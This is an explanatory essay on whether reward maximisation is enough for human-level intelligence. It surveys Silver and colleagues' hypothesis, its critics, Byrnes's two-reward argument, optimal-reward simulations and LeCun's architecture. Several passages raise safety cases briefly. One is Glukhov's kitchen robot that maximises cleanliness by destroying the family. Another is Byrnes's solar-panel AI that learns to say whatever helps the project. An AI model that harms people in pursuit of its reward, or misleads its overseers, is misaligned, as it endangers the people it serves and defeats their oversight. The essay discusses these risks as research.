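# Is reward maximisation necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and what else does the human mind require?

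## What the claim says and the ideas needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, which actions bring it more reward. Reward here is a number that the system receives at each moment, measuring how well things are going relative to its goal. In *Reward is enough*, four researchers at DeepMind (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it, from perception to language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Critics commonly reply that human-level intelligence does need reward maximisation, but that a human mind also depends on such things as anticipation, the avoidance of punishment and the regulation of emotion.

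The reply makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. If reward maximisation is necessary, nothing reaches human-level intelligence without it, so a single system that did would be a counterexample. The claim that it is not sufficient means that an agent could maximise reward very well and still lack some part of human intelligence. Some people think reward is enough, some think it needs other components, and some object that a single number is too poor a measure of human aims. Others think intelligence does not need reward at all.

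To show that reward is insufficient, a critic has to identify something that a good reward maximiser, in a world as rich as ours, would fail to acquire. Naming another ingredient of the mind is not enough, because maximising reward might produce that ingredient too. Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel, which needs memory to find the nuts it has buried. They argue that a squirrel that remembers goes hungry less, so minimising hunger leads to memory. They tie their claim to complex environments and allow for inborn knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's readiness to run from a lion. In McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, the lecturer suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" is perhaps the better name.

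The claim that reward maximisation is necessary has a weak and a strong reading. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises the possibility that any system able to achieve all that we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward, "at least implicitly". On this weak reading, an observer can describe the system as a reward maximiser whatever goes on inside it, so accepting the reading doesn't commit anyone to a view of how minds work. On the strong reading, a reward signal must have helped produce the intelligence. A chess program written by hand, rule by rule, could satisfy the weak reading but not the strong one.

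### Agent, reward, value and policy

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and everything else is its environment. Silver and colleagues count even an animal's own body as part of the environment, so hunger reaches the agent from outside, much as the sight of food does. At each step the agent observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each possible action.

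Reward can be positive, negative or zero, and it is not the same as pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a 2023 discussion between the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who bears pain in training for the sake of a later achievement. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

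What the agent maximises is the total over time, and later rewards usually count for less. If R is the reward at each step, the discounted return from time t is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it comes at the next step, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 a step after that. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next reward, and one with γ near 1 is far-sighted. Discounting also keeps the sum finite: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up, at γ = 0.9, to 10.

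The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it under a given policy. Reward and value often differ. For someone with a bad tooth, an hour in the dentist's chair has low reward but high value. Good decisions depend on value, so much of reinforcement learning consists of methods for estimating it.

One such method, temporal-difference learning, lets the agent improve its estimates without waiting to see how everything turns out. At each step the agent compares its old forecast with the reward that came plus its new forecast. The gap is the prediction error:

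δ(t) = R(t+1) + γV(S(t+1)) − V(S(t))

Here S(t) is the state at time t and V is the agent's current estimate of a state's value. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the better one by adding αδ(t) to V(S(t)), where α sets how fast the agent learns.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times. One step later it goes off, and one step after that a thirsty animal gets juice worth 10. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let all values start at zero. Before the light comes on, the value stays at about zero, because most such moments don't lead to juice.

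| Trial | Error when light comes on | Error when light goes off | Error when juice is due | Value of "light on" afterwards | Value of "waiting" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 1.25 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| A later trial without juice | 8.1 | 0 | −10 | 9 | 5 |

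On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, because the animal hasn't yet learned that the light predicts it. On the second, the step from light to waiting produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, because the animal has moved into a state it now rates at 5. Over further trials the surprise moves earlier, until the light produces all of it and the juice none. If the juice then fails to come, the error is −10. Some dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain fire in a similar pattern.

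An agent can register a loss long before any reward is due. The book chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes a cleaning robot that earns reward by removing dust. On its way to a dusty room, the robot finds the door locked. Its forecast of future reward drops, and the prediction error is negative at once. So even the most basic reward learner has a simple form of anticipation, and a critic who lists anticipation as a missing component must mean something richer.

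### Habits, planning and learning without reward

An agent can use values in two different ways. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives another example, a delivery robot that often goes to the town hall. After many trips, it has stored each building's distance from the town hall, and it heads for the neighbouring building with the shortest stored distance. It can also store a value for each action in each state, and then it doesn't need to know where its actions lead. This behaviour resembles habit. It is fast, but it takes a lot of experience to build and adapts badly. If a bridge closes, the stored values stay wrong until the robot has made enough fruitless trips to correct them.

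A planning robot has a map, or more generally a model of what its actions lead to. It can cross the bridge off the map and work out a new route before setting off. This can take a lot of computation. With four choices at each corner, looking ten corners ahead means considering more than a million routes. People seem to do both, and both are ways of maximising reward.

In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, such as the next word of a text, and corrects itself by how far off it was. Its prediction error concerns the data, and it receives no reward. Such a system might learn the model of the world that a planner uses without having any goal to plan for. Silver and colleagues argue that prediction alone therefore cannot be enough for goal-directed intelligence, because it supplies no principle for choosing actions.

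That argument is strong against a system that predicts the weather but weaker against one that predicts what people do, because a machine that can forecast a competent person's next move can make that move itself. Silver and colleagues accept that learning from human examples is a way to mimic human intelligence, but they object that the result may not go beyond what people have already done. Whether reward is necessary therefore depends partly on how much imitation can achieve.

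### Three processes with one name

Researchers speak of reward maximisation in evolution, in the learning of a single animal and in the training of an AI system. The three differ in what serves as the reward and in what changes as a result.

Natural selection raises reproductive success over generations because variants that leave more offspring become more common. No animal has to care about reproductive success or receive it as a signal. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward. They suggest that selection may explain the brain a baby starts with, while learning from an internal reward explains how that brain becomes an adult's.

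Within its lifetime, an animal learns from internal reward, the signals its own nervous system produces for things like food, warmth or company. This reward is different from fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated the relation between the two as a design problem, in which the best reward function is the one that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness. That function need not resemble fitness. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) asked why people care about food for its own sake instead of caring about offspring alone. They answered that evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, but only the individual knows where food is today. An inborn taste for food lets a person's choices use both kinds of information.

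In a training run, software scores what an AI system did and adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When training ends, the reward usually stops, and the system keeps behaving as it was trained to. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes this process by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Reward for putting away trash strengthens whatever routines recognised and fetched the trash, but this does not imply that the finished system seeks reward. The essay also makes the stronger claim that agents trained this way will not come to value reward above all else. That is a prediction about what such systems happen to learn, and testing it requires experiments on trained systems.

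A woman takes a short cut through her town to a bakery. Did reward maximisation produce her sense of direction? In evolutionary terms it did, almost trivially, because ancestors who could find their way to food left more descendants. Anyone who accepts natural selection will accept something similar for most useful abilities. The claim is doubtful for learning within her own lifetime, because she may have learned the street plan on idle walks, before she ever wanted bread from that shop, when nothing depended on her getting it right. A defender can answer that the novelty or interest of idle walks is itself a reward, but then has to show that her brain produces such a reward and that she learned the streets from it. If engineers used reward to train a robot to reach the bakery, reward was certainly at work, but it remains an open question whether the robot now pursues reward or just bakeries.

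The choice of reward can make the claim trivial in another way. For any behaviour, one can define a reward for exactly that behaviour, such as a point for each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mean something much stronger. On their hypothesis, grammar and other abilities would arise because they help an agent obtain rewards that are defined without reference to those abilities, such as relief from hunger.

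### Ability and behaviour

One might want reward to explain ability, meaning the power to solve problems as well as people do, or behaviour, meaning everything people do, including grieving, playing and ruining themselves. The 2021 paper is about intelligence and its abilities, though Silver and colleagues invite readers to consider how emotions might also serve reward.

A theory can explain human-level intelligence without explaining the whole human mind. An AI system that proves new theorems but never mourns has a human-level ability, but its success doesn't explain why people grieve. People's grief also doesn't show that a mind without it would be less able.

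Grief is hard for a reward theory to explain because mourning cannot bring the dead person back, and it is not obvious what reward it obtains. A defender may reply that grief is a consequence of attachments that are rewarding on the whole. Play fits the theory more easily if we suppose that it is rewarding in itself, but a theorist who adds a new reward for every puzzling behaviour explains none of them.

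Some self-defeating acts are consistent with reward maximisation. Ainslie (2024) argues that natural selection is too slow to steer behaviour directly, so goals must rest on patterns of reward, and that addictions draw on reward in the same way as adaptive choices. Discounting can make a harmful choice the one that maximises reward. If a drink brings a reward of 10 now and a penalty of 30 ten steps later, a discount factor of γ = 0.8 per step shrinks the penalty to about 3.2, so drinking maximises discounted reward despite the later harm. At γ = 0.95 the penalty shrinks only to about 18, so abstaining is better. But a constant γ cannot explain why someone resolves in the morning not to drink and then drinks in the evening, because the ranking of the two options does not change as the evening approaches.

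### Two hypotheses about reward

Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. That hypothesis is about goals, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about abilities, and Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two.

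The two claims are easy to confuse because a definition of intelligence links them. The computer scientist John McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that if he is right, and if every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning in general would be enough to build artificial intelligence. That conclusion is about an agent that can pursue any goal it is given, whereas Silver and colleagues have in mind an agent with one goal, perhaps a very simple one, that becomes generally able because its world is so demanding. They separately conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error would develop this general ability in practice, but they don't guarantee how much experience it would take.

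Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss expresses the goal of chess, but an agent that pursued it might never learn to do anything except play chess. There may also be aims that no one can place on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples, and they show that the reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions of consistency. Even if such aims exist, an animal driven by hunger alone might still come to see, remember and bargain, so they count against only the reward hypothesis. Evidence against the other hypothesis would be something like an agent that maximised its reward in a world where talking earned reward, yet never learned to talk.

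## The case that reward is enough

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling the objects in a picture or predicting the next word of a text. Silver and colleagues asked whether a single goal could produce all of these abilities. They argue that animals live in a world so complicated that doing well in it by almost any standard takes many abilities. An agent that maximises reward in such a world must therefore have those abilities, even if the reward itself has nothing to do with them.

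"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only aim is to be less hungry. To achieve it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff about where they are so that no one steals the nuts. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person judges now and then. The robot must recognise a fork under a crust of food or a pile of plates. It would also do better if it understood conversation, which can warn it of mess to come, and if it could persuade young children to make less mess.

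One example is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to understand tides, recruit helpers, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually build a corporation. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may matter little, because so many different rewards call for the same abilities. But it helps that the pebble reward has no upper limit, since an agent rewarded for only its first ten pebbles could stop there. The agent's capacity matters too. Squirrels live in the same world as humans and would surely be less hungry if they built machines to harvest nuts, but they don't build them.

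Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, draws a different conclusion from the kitchen example. A robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because it can't be allowed to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. Some of the intelligence then comes from the designer. This is a serious objection about safety, but a weaker one to the claim that reward can produce ability, because a robot that could destroy a household would need plenty of perception, planning and knowledge of people. The example does show that we can't predict from the reward alone which abilities a robot will learn, since one that can get rid of the children doesn't need to learn how to coax them into making less mess.

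### One ability at a time

Silver and colleagues then discuss several abilities, beginning with knowledge. Some knowledge can be innate, as it is in a newborn gazelle, but not all of it can be. A human child may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and may later hunt or farm, face locusts or war, or go blind. No brain could hold the knowledge for all these lives, so each person has to learn what their own life requires.

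Programmers usually train a vision system on labelled pictures and score it on how many it gets right. In life, some mistakes do more harm than others. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for someone walking. Turning to look also takes time and energy, and an animal often has to act in order to perceive, as when it hits a nut with a rock to see if the nut will break. Reward can reflect all of this. Glukhov objects that the benefits and drawbacks of a sense have no common unit, citing web-building spiders, which see poorly but have a fine sense of touch. But the spider fits the reward account quite well if we apply the account to evolution. Where good eyes would leave a web-builder with fewer offspring overall, natural selection will favour spiders without them.

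Social intelligence is the ability to deal with other agents. Game theorists often study it by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead treat the other agents as part of one agent's environment. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which on average wins as often as it loses against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. A reward maximiser that notices this will always play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. If the opponent starts to adapt, the maximiser has to vary its play and hide its intentions, so bluffing emerges too.

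On language, the paper acknowledges that programs trained to predict text had achieved a lot by 2021, but argues that speech also has purposes and consequences. A salesperson learns to talk in ways that sell. People facing a new disease or a rival's new grievance have to find words that no existing body of text contains. An agent that can eat only if it negotiates for food, or explains how to grow it, has a reason to learn such language. Glukhov thinks this might explain simple uses of language but not literature or philosophy, which can require great sacrifices from their inventors and bring them nothing in return.

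Silver and colleagues treat generalisation and imitation similarly. Researchers often test generalisation by moving a system from one task to another, whereas a fruit-eating animal has to generalise within a single life because it meets a new tree every day. Researchers often set up imitation by giving a system a record of a teacher's actions. A baby without such a record has to watch its mother and work out how her body corresponds to its own, and it also sees some behaviour that it would do better not to copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that reward could drive this broader kind of learning too. They treat general intelligence as the ability to meet all such demands, arising from one reward in one sufficiently varied life.

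The paper only mentions emotions in a list of further abilities that it leaves to the reader. Sutton gave a partial account of them in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. He said that a scientist who wins a grant hasn't received any reward yet but now expects more of it, and that this increase feels good. He agreed that a future robot should have a sense of well-being as its expected reward rises. This might explain delight and disappointment, but it doesn't distinguish fear from shame, both of which could be falls in expected reward, or explain why people work to calm themselves.

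### Behaviourism and economic man

The reward account of language has a precedent in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by the rewards that had followed earlier speech. Skinner was the best-known of the behaviourists, who explained what people and animals do by their history of stimuli and rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book in 1959, and in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* the critic Roitblat uses one of Chomsky's arguments against the 2021 paper. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting had previously earned a reward for that word. But if the person had said "crooked" or suggested lunch instead, Skinner could have assumed a past reward for that too.

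Silver and colleagues reply in one sentence that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, allows an agent to construct and use internal state. Internal state is what the agent retains from its past, such as a memory of where it has already looked or a guess about what someone wants. Two agents in different states can respond differently to the same painting. Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied inner states and only considered them secondary to an organism's genes and history. On this view, states, actions and rewards are just new names for stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Sutton told Hanson that he had not studied the old controversy carefully, but that it could hardly apply to a field that is entirely about the algorithms inside the mind.

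Sutton is right about the field, which studies value estimates and learned models as working parts of an agent. But the 2021 paper deliberately leaves the agent's workings aside and bases its explanation on reward and environment, much as Skinner did. Chomsky's objection therefore still applies wherever nobody can identify the reward independently of the behaviour. We can identify it for a Go program, because a programmer wrote it down, but not for a person looking at a painting.

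Glukhov also compares the reward maximiser to economic man, the figure in economic theory who pursues wealth by the most effective means. Real people often don't. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or even to lose, while the rest of society gets most of the benefit, and many criminals would have earned more over their lives from lawful work. These cases show that people do not maximise income, but they are weaker evidence that people do not maximise reward, which might include the thrill of a robbery or the satisfaction of making something. Glukhov anticipates this reply and objects that once reward covers every such motive, no one can say what the innovator is maximising.

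### Can the hypothesis fail?

Roitblat takes this worry further and calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". "Reward is enough" adopts McCarthy's definition of intelligence and measures the achievement of goals by reward. Explaining intelligence by reward maximisation is then circular, like the answer in Molière's play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton comes close to accepting this. He told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the definition doesn't settle claims about particular abilities, such as that an animal searching for food needs a memory or that a pebble collector would learn to talk.

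It is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis. If an agent in a simulated world never learns to talk, a defender can say that the world was not rich enough or that the agent was not good enough at maximising reward. "Reward is enough" allows a good agent to use algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Lecture slides from a 2025 McGill course call the paper a thought experiment and describe most environments in reinforcement-learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". To test the hypothesis, someone would have to name the world, the reward and the expected abilities in advance.

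Some abilities may also be by-products. Roitblat borrows the example of spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left where two arches meet, from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are decorated, but the architect did not choose arches to create them. A talent for abstract mathematics could similarly be a side effect of abilities that brought our ancestors food and allies. That would contradict the claim that every ability serves reward, although an agent could still acquire the talent while maximising reward.

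### Learning by trial and error

The main hypothesis describes what a good reward maximiser would be able to do, however it came about. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture how to make one: powerful trial-and-error learners would, in practice, become generally intelligent. Over a long life, an agent meets more situations than any designer could prepare it for. They argue that if it keeps improving its reward, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. The weak point is the assumption that the agent keeps improving, since learners can get stuck. An agent whose first clumsy attempts at speech bring no reward may give up long before it could speak well enough to be rewarded.

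Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these in the course of learning to win, and discovered new opening sequences. When applied to chess, the same method learned about king safety and piece mobility. Silver and colleagues also mention programs that learned Atari games from the score and robots that learned to grasp objects. They acknowledge that all these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

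Roitblat points out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a way to represent the board and a procedure for searching through possible moves. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, or that it couldn't pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. Roitblat argues that reward can only select among options that already exist, so a mouse in a cave, for example, does not learn to fly like a bat.

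This criticism doesn't affect the main hypothesis, which allows for innate structure. It does weaken AlphaZero as evidence for the conjecture, because learners in the natural world are not given a set of rules as AlphaZero was. But new options can also come from combining existing ones. AlphaZero found its new openings itself, by combining moves that the rules allowed. Sutton's more recent work accepts that learning needs a supply of new possibilities. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he describes an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new, randomly set units to a neural network while it learns. Ordinary training then tests which units are useful.

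Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and they note that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. Learning from reward is also difficult in chess, where a player may make forty moves before receiving a single informative reward. They respond that an effective agent can use other signals as well. It can learn from changes in its estimate of its chances before the game ends, and from watching other agents. If it builds a model of the world, it can learn from everything it observes. In their account, all this learning serves to maximise reward.

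### Why the paper rejects other principles

Silver and colleagues consider several alternatives to reward maximisation. Prediction gives an agent no way to choose its actions. They argue that supervised learning from human examples could not produce an intelligence that pursues non-human goals in non-human environments. Offline learning, in which a system studies a fixed collection of recorded experience, is limited by what the collection contains. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act can instead try things out where its knowledge is weakest.

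Silver and colleagues also reject free-energy minimisation, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains work to keep surprise low. They grant that this may produce several natural abilities, but object that no one could direct the resulting intelligence towards a wide range of goals. It might therefore lack the social skill to win a mate or the tactical skill to checkmate an opponent.

At most, these arguments show that the rivals fall short of an intelligence that can pursue any goal and go beyond what people have already done. Human-level ability requires less than that. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level", but that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence in many important fields. Someone could accept this limit on imitation and still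 doubt that human-level intelligence requires reward.

### Where Silver and Sutton stand now

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton restate the earlier hypothesis more cautiously, writing that "there is an argument" that a single reward, maximised very effectively, may be enough for broad intelligence. Their main concern is where rewards should come from. Developers of language models often ask an expert to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A cake recipe, for example, would be judged by people who ate the cake rather than by an expert who read the recipe. Expert judgement limits what a system can learn, because experts cannot reward a recipe whose merits they fail to see. Their example of learning beyond that limit is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs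 and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also recognise that an agent that maximises one fixed signal would be of little use to people who want different things from it. They propose a neural network that turns what the user says and what happens in the world into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user is unhappy with the results, the network adjusts the reward. This partly answers Glukhov's point about the kitchen robot, since signs of human alarm could change the reward before the robot did serious harm, though Silver and Sutton admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. The proposal also confirms part of Glukhov's point, because people still have to supply the aims. The network still outputs a single number, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object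 to in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

When Hanson asked why the 2021 paper included so little about mental models, Sutton replied that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". An agent needs a model of the world to get reward, so reward gives it a reason to build one. On this reading, a critic who says that a mind also needs anticipation disagrees with Sutton only if the critic also thinks anticipation must come from something other than the pursuit of reward. The McGill slides' alternative title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", is more modest in another way, because it could still be true if some goals could not be measured on a single scale.

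In *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of a 2025 talk, Sutton writes that AI still needs continual learning, models of the world, planning, and high-level knowledge that an agent can learn for itself. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto to build agents with these abilities. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models that use abstractions the system has discovered for itself, like the private vocabulary that elite athletes develop for parts of a movement.

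Silver left Google DeepMind for his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, it raised $1.1 billion in April and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the plan as "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". Sutton is less strict. He says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he criticises language models because they stop learning once people begin to use them. The 2021 paper also allowed agents to inherit knowledge and learn by watching others, so Ineffable could fail without refuting it. If Ineffable succeeds, it will have shown that trial and error can produce general intelligence without any human examples.

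## The case that reward needs other components beside it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks reinforcement learning is a key part of how animals learn within their lifetimes, and he expects human-level AI to use it too. But in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), an essay that shares its title with Glukhov's, he argues that a brain would work badly if one reward trained every part of it. He tries to show this with the examples of a songbird and a camper.

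### A songbird that needs two rewards

Someone designing a young songbird's brain would have to decide how to reward its singing. The bird has an inborn circuit that scores how good its song sounds, and it learns by trial and error from a reward. The obvious rule is to reward better songs more. But the bird also has to divide its day between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise.

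Suppose the circuit scores songs from 0 to 10, and looking for food brings a reward of 5. If the reward for singing equals the score, a beginner bird that scores 2 gets more from looking for food, so it stops practising. If the reward is instead 10 minus the score, the beginner gets 8 for singing and keeps practising. But a song that scores 1 now brings 9, so the bird learns to sing worse.

Byrnes considers other reward rules. Rewarding improvement would not work for a bird that improves slowly, because it would get almost no reward for practising just when it should persist. Rewarding the thought of wanting to sing well would require the bird to have that thought, which it probably cannot, and its genes to identify that thought in its brain. His solution is two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the singing muscles gets more reward for better songs, and the part that decides how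 to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the songs are bad. Byrnes says songbirds evolved exactly this arrangement, citing work by Fee and Goldberg.

Adam Marblestone's Asterisk article *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes related evidence from songbirds. Certain dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song that the bird learned from its tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. This is good evidence for a special signal about the song's accuracy, but it doesn't show that a second signal makes practice more rewarding for bad singers.

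A beginner bird can't know how valuable practice is until it has practised long enough to hear its song improve. Practice that brings little reward today has high value if better songs will bring more reward for years, so a far-sighted bird might manage with one reward. But once it sings well, it might sing all day and neglect to eat. Byrnes argues more broadly that the outcome a designer wants often can't serve as the reward within a lifetime. "Don't die" is another of his examples, since an animal can't learn from its own death.

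### Why beliefs should not learn from reward

In Byrnes's other example, a designer rebuilds the brain of a man named Ned. Whenever something very bad happens to Ned, the new brain receives a bad signal and adjusts all its connections to make that signal less likely in similar situations. Engineers train artificial neural networks in much the same way. One night, while Ned is camping in the outback, a scuttling noise wakes him. He opens his eyes and sees an enormous spider coming straight at him.

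The rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the designer intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce his chance of another fright. Byrnes calls this problem wishful thinking. He says that to avoid it, a mind needs one part that learns to get reward and another that learns what is true. He takes this division from the AI researcher Abram Demski.

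If the fright is what punishes Ned, he is better off not seeing the spider, but if the punishment is the bite, not seeing the spider makes things worse. The Atari programs that Silver and colleagues mention used the game's score to learn to recognise objects, and overlooking an enemy would not have helped them, because they would still have lost a life. An animal has no such independent score, so its own brain has to produce the reward, partly from what it perceives. It could therefore increase its reward by misperceiving. Ned's example shows that perception needs protection from any reward that depends on it, but not that reward can never train perception.

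Byrnes thinks that real brains have this protection. The early stages of sensory processing seem to learn purely by prediction, and some later stages seem to have a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. The hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the main reward and seem to learn hardly anything. If they learned to maximise that reward, they could just produce more of it. Byrnes sees the effects in his own behaviour. He knows that a certain narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but he turns back because his brainstem reacts as if it were not.

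Byrnes applies the same idea to AI. Suppose a system is inventing a better solar panel and reporting its progress to people. If a single reward trains both its designs and its words, it may learn to say whatever helps the project. He would train the part that chooses the words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication. This is an argument about safety, since a manipulative system might still design excellent panels.

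### The best reward for a limited learner

The songbird's rewards differ from what its designer ultimately wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, studied such differences with a formula, building on their 2009 idea that the best reward is the one that leads a learner to the highest fitness. Finding that reward is now known as the optimal reward problem, and fitness can be any standard by which an outsider judges the agent's life. The best reward function is

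r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

r is a reward function, h is the history of a lifetime spent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over all the environments the agent might face. To find r*, one lets the agent live in many environments with each candidate reward function and picks the function with the highest average fitness. Fitness itself is one of the candidates, so r* can't do worse than fitness, and it might do better if the agent has limits.

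In one simulation, a bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of its world and uses it to plan every step, but it treats what it currently observes as all there is to know, so it can't take account of which corridors it has just searched.

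Singh and colleagues searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action last taken 2 steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken 20 steps ago earns 0.95.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
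| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mix found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that got reward only for eating did much worse than the one that moved at random. Its model predicted worms where the bird had already eaten one, so the bird got stuck. The novelty reward kept sending the bird into corridors it hadn't visited lately. The best mix of rewards still gave some weight to eating, because otherwise the bird would have eaten worms only by accident.

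Another simulation produced something like play. Food was in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one penalised hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). With this reward function, the agent opened boxes while they were still empty, and it was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions led to even more box-opening but left the agent too little time to eat.

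Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity and play largely make up for an agent's limits, such as a short life or an incomplete view of the world. The simulated bird would probably need no novelty reward if it could remember which corridors it had searched. According to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), the same group later studied when a limited agent should use its computing power to improve its reward rather than to plan its next action.

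These worlds are tiny, and we can't infer from the results how much curiosity a real animal needs. The novelty bonus is still a reward, and the bird still maximises a single number, so the simulation doesn't show that a mind needs anything besides reward. It is stronger evidence against the suggestion in the 2021 paper, which Singh also co-wrote, that the choice of reward may matter little, because the bird with the obvious reward ate about one worm in its whole life.

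### LeCun's design for a mind

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, proposed a design in which reward is one part among several. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down for a bend. He thinks the teenager has the advantage of a world model, an understanding of how things behave that people build up mostly by watching, and so can foresee a skid without having been in one.

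In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would result. A cost module scores those states for discomfort, and the actor changes its proposal to lower the score. The system carries out the first action and starts again.

The discomfort score has two parts. The first, the intrinsic cost, is built in and never changes. It covers things like pain and hunger, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds damage to the agent and violations of built-in rules of behaviour. LeCun suggests that this cost could also fall when a robot stands up, meets something new or sees joy in the people around it, which would give the robot reasons to walk, explore and care about others. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost,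 so its output is an estimate of value with the sign reversed.

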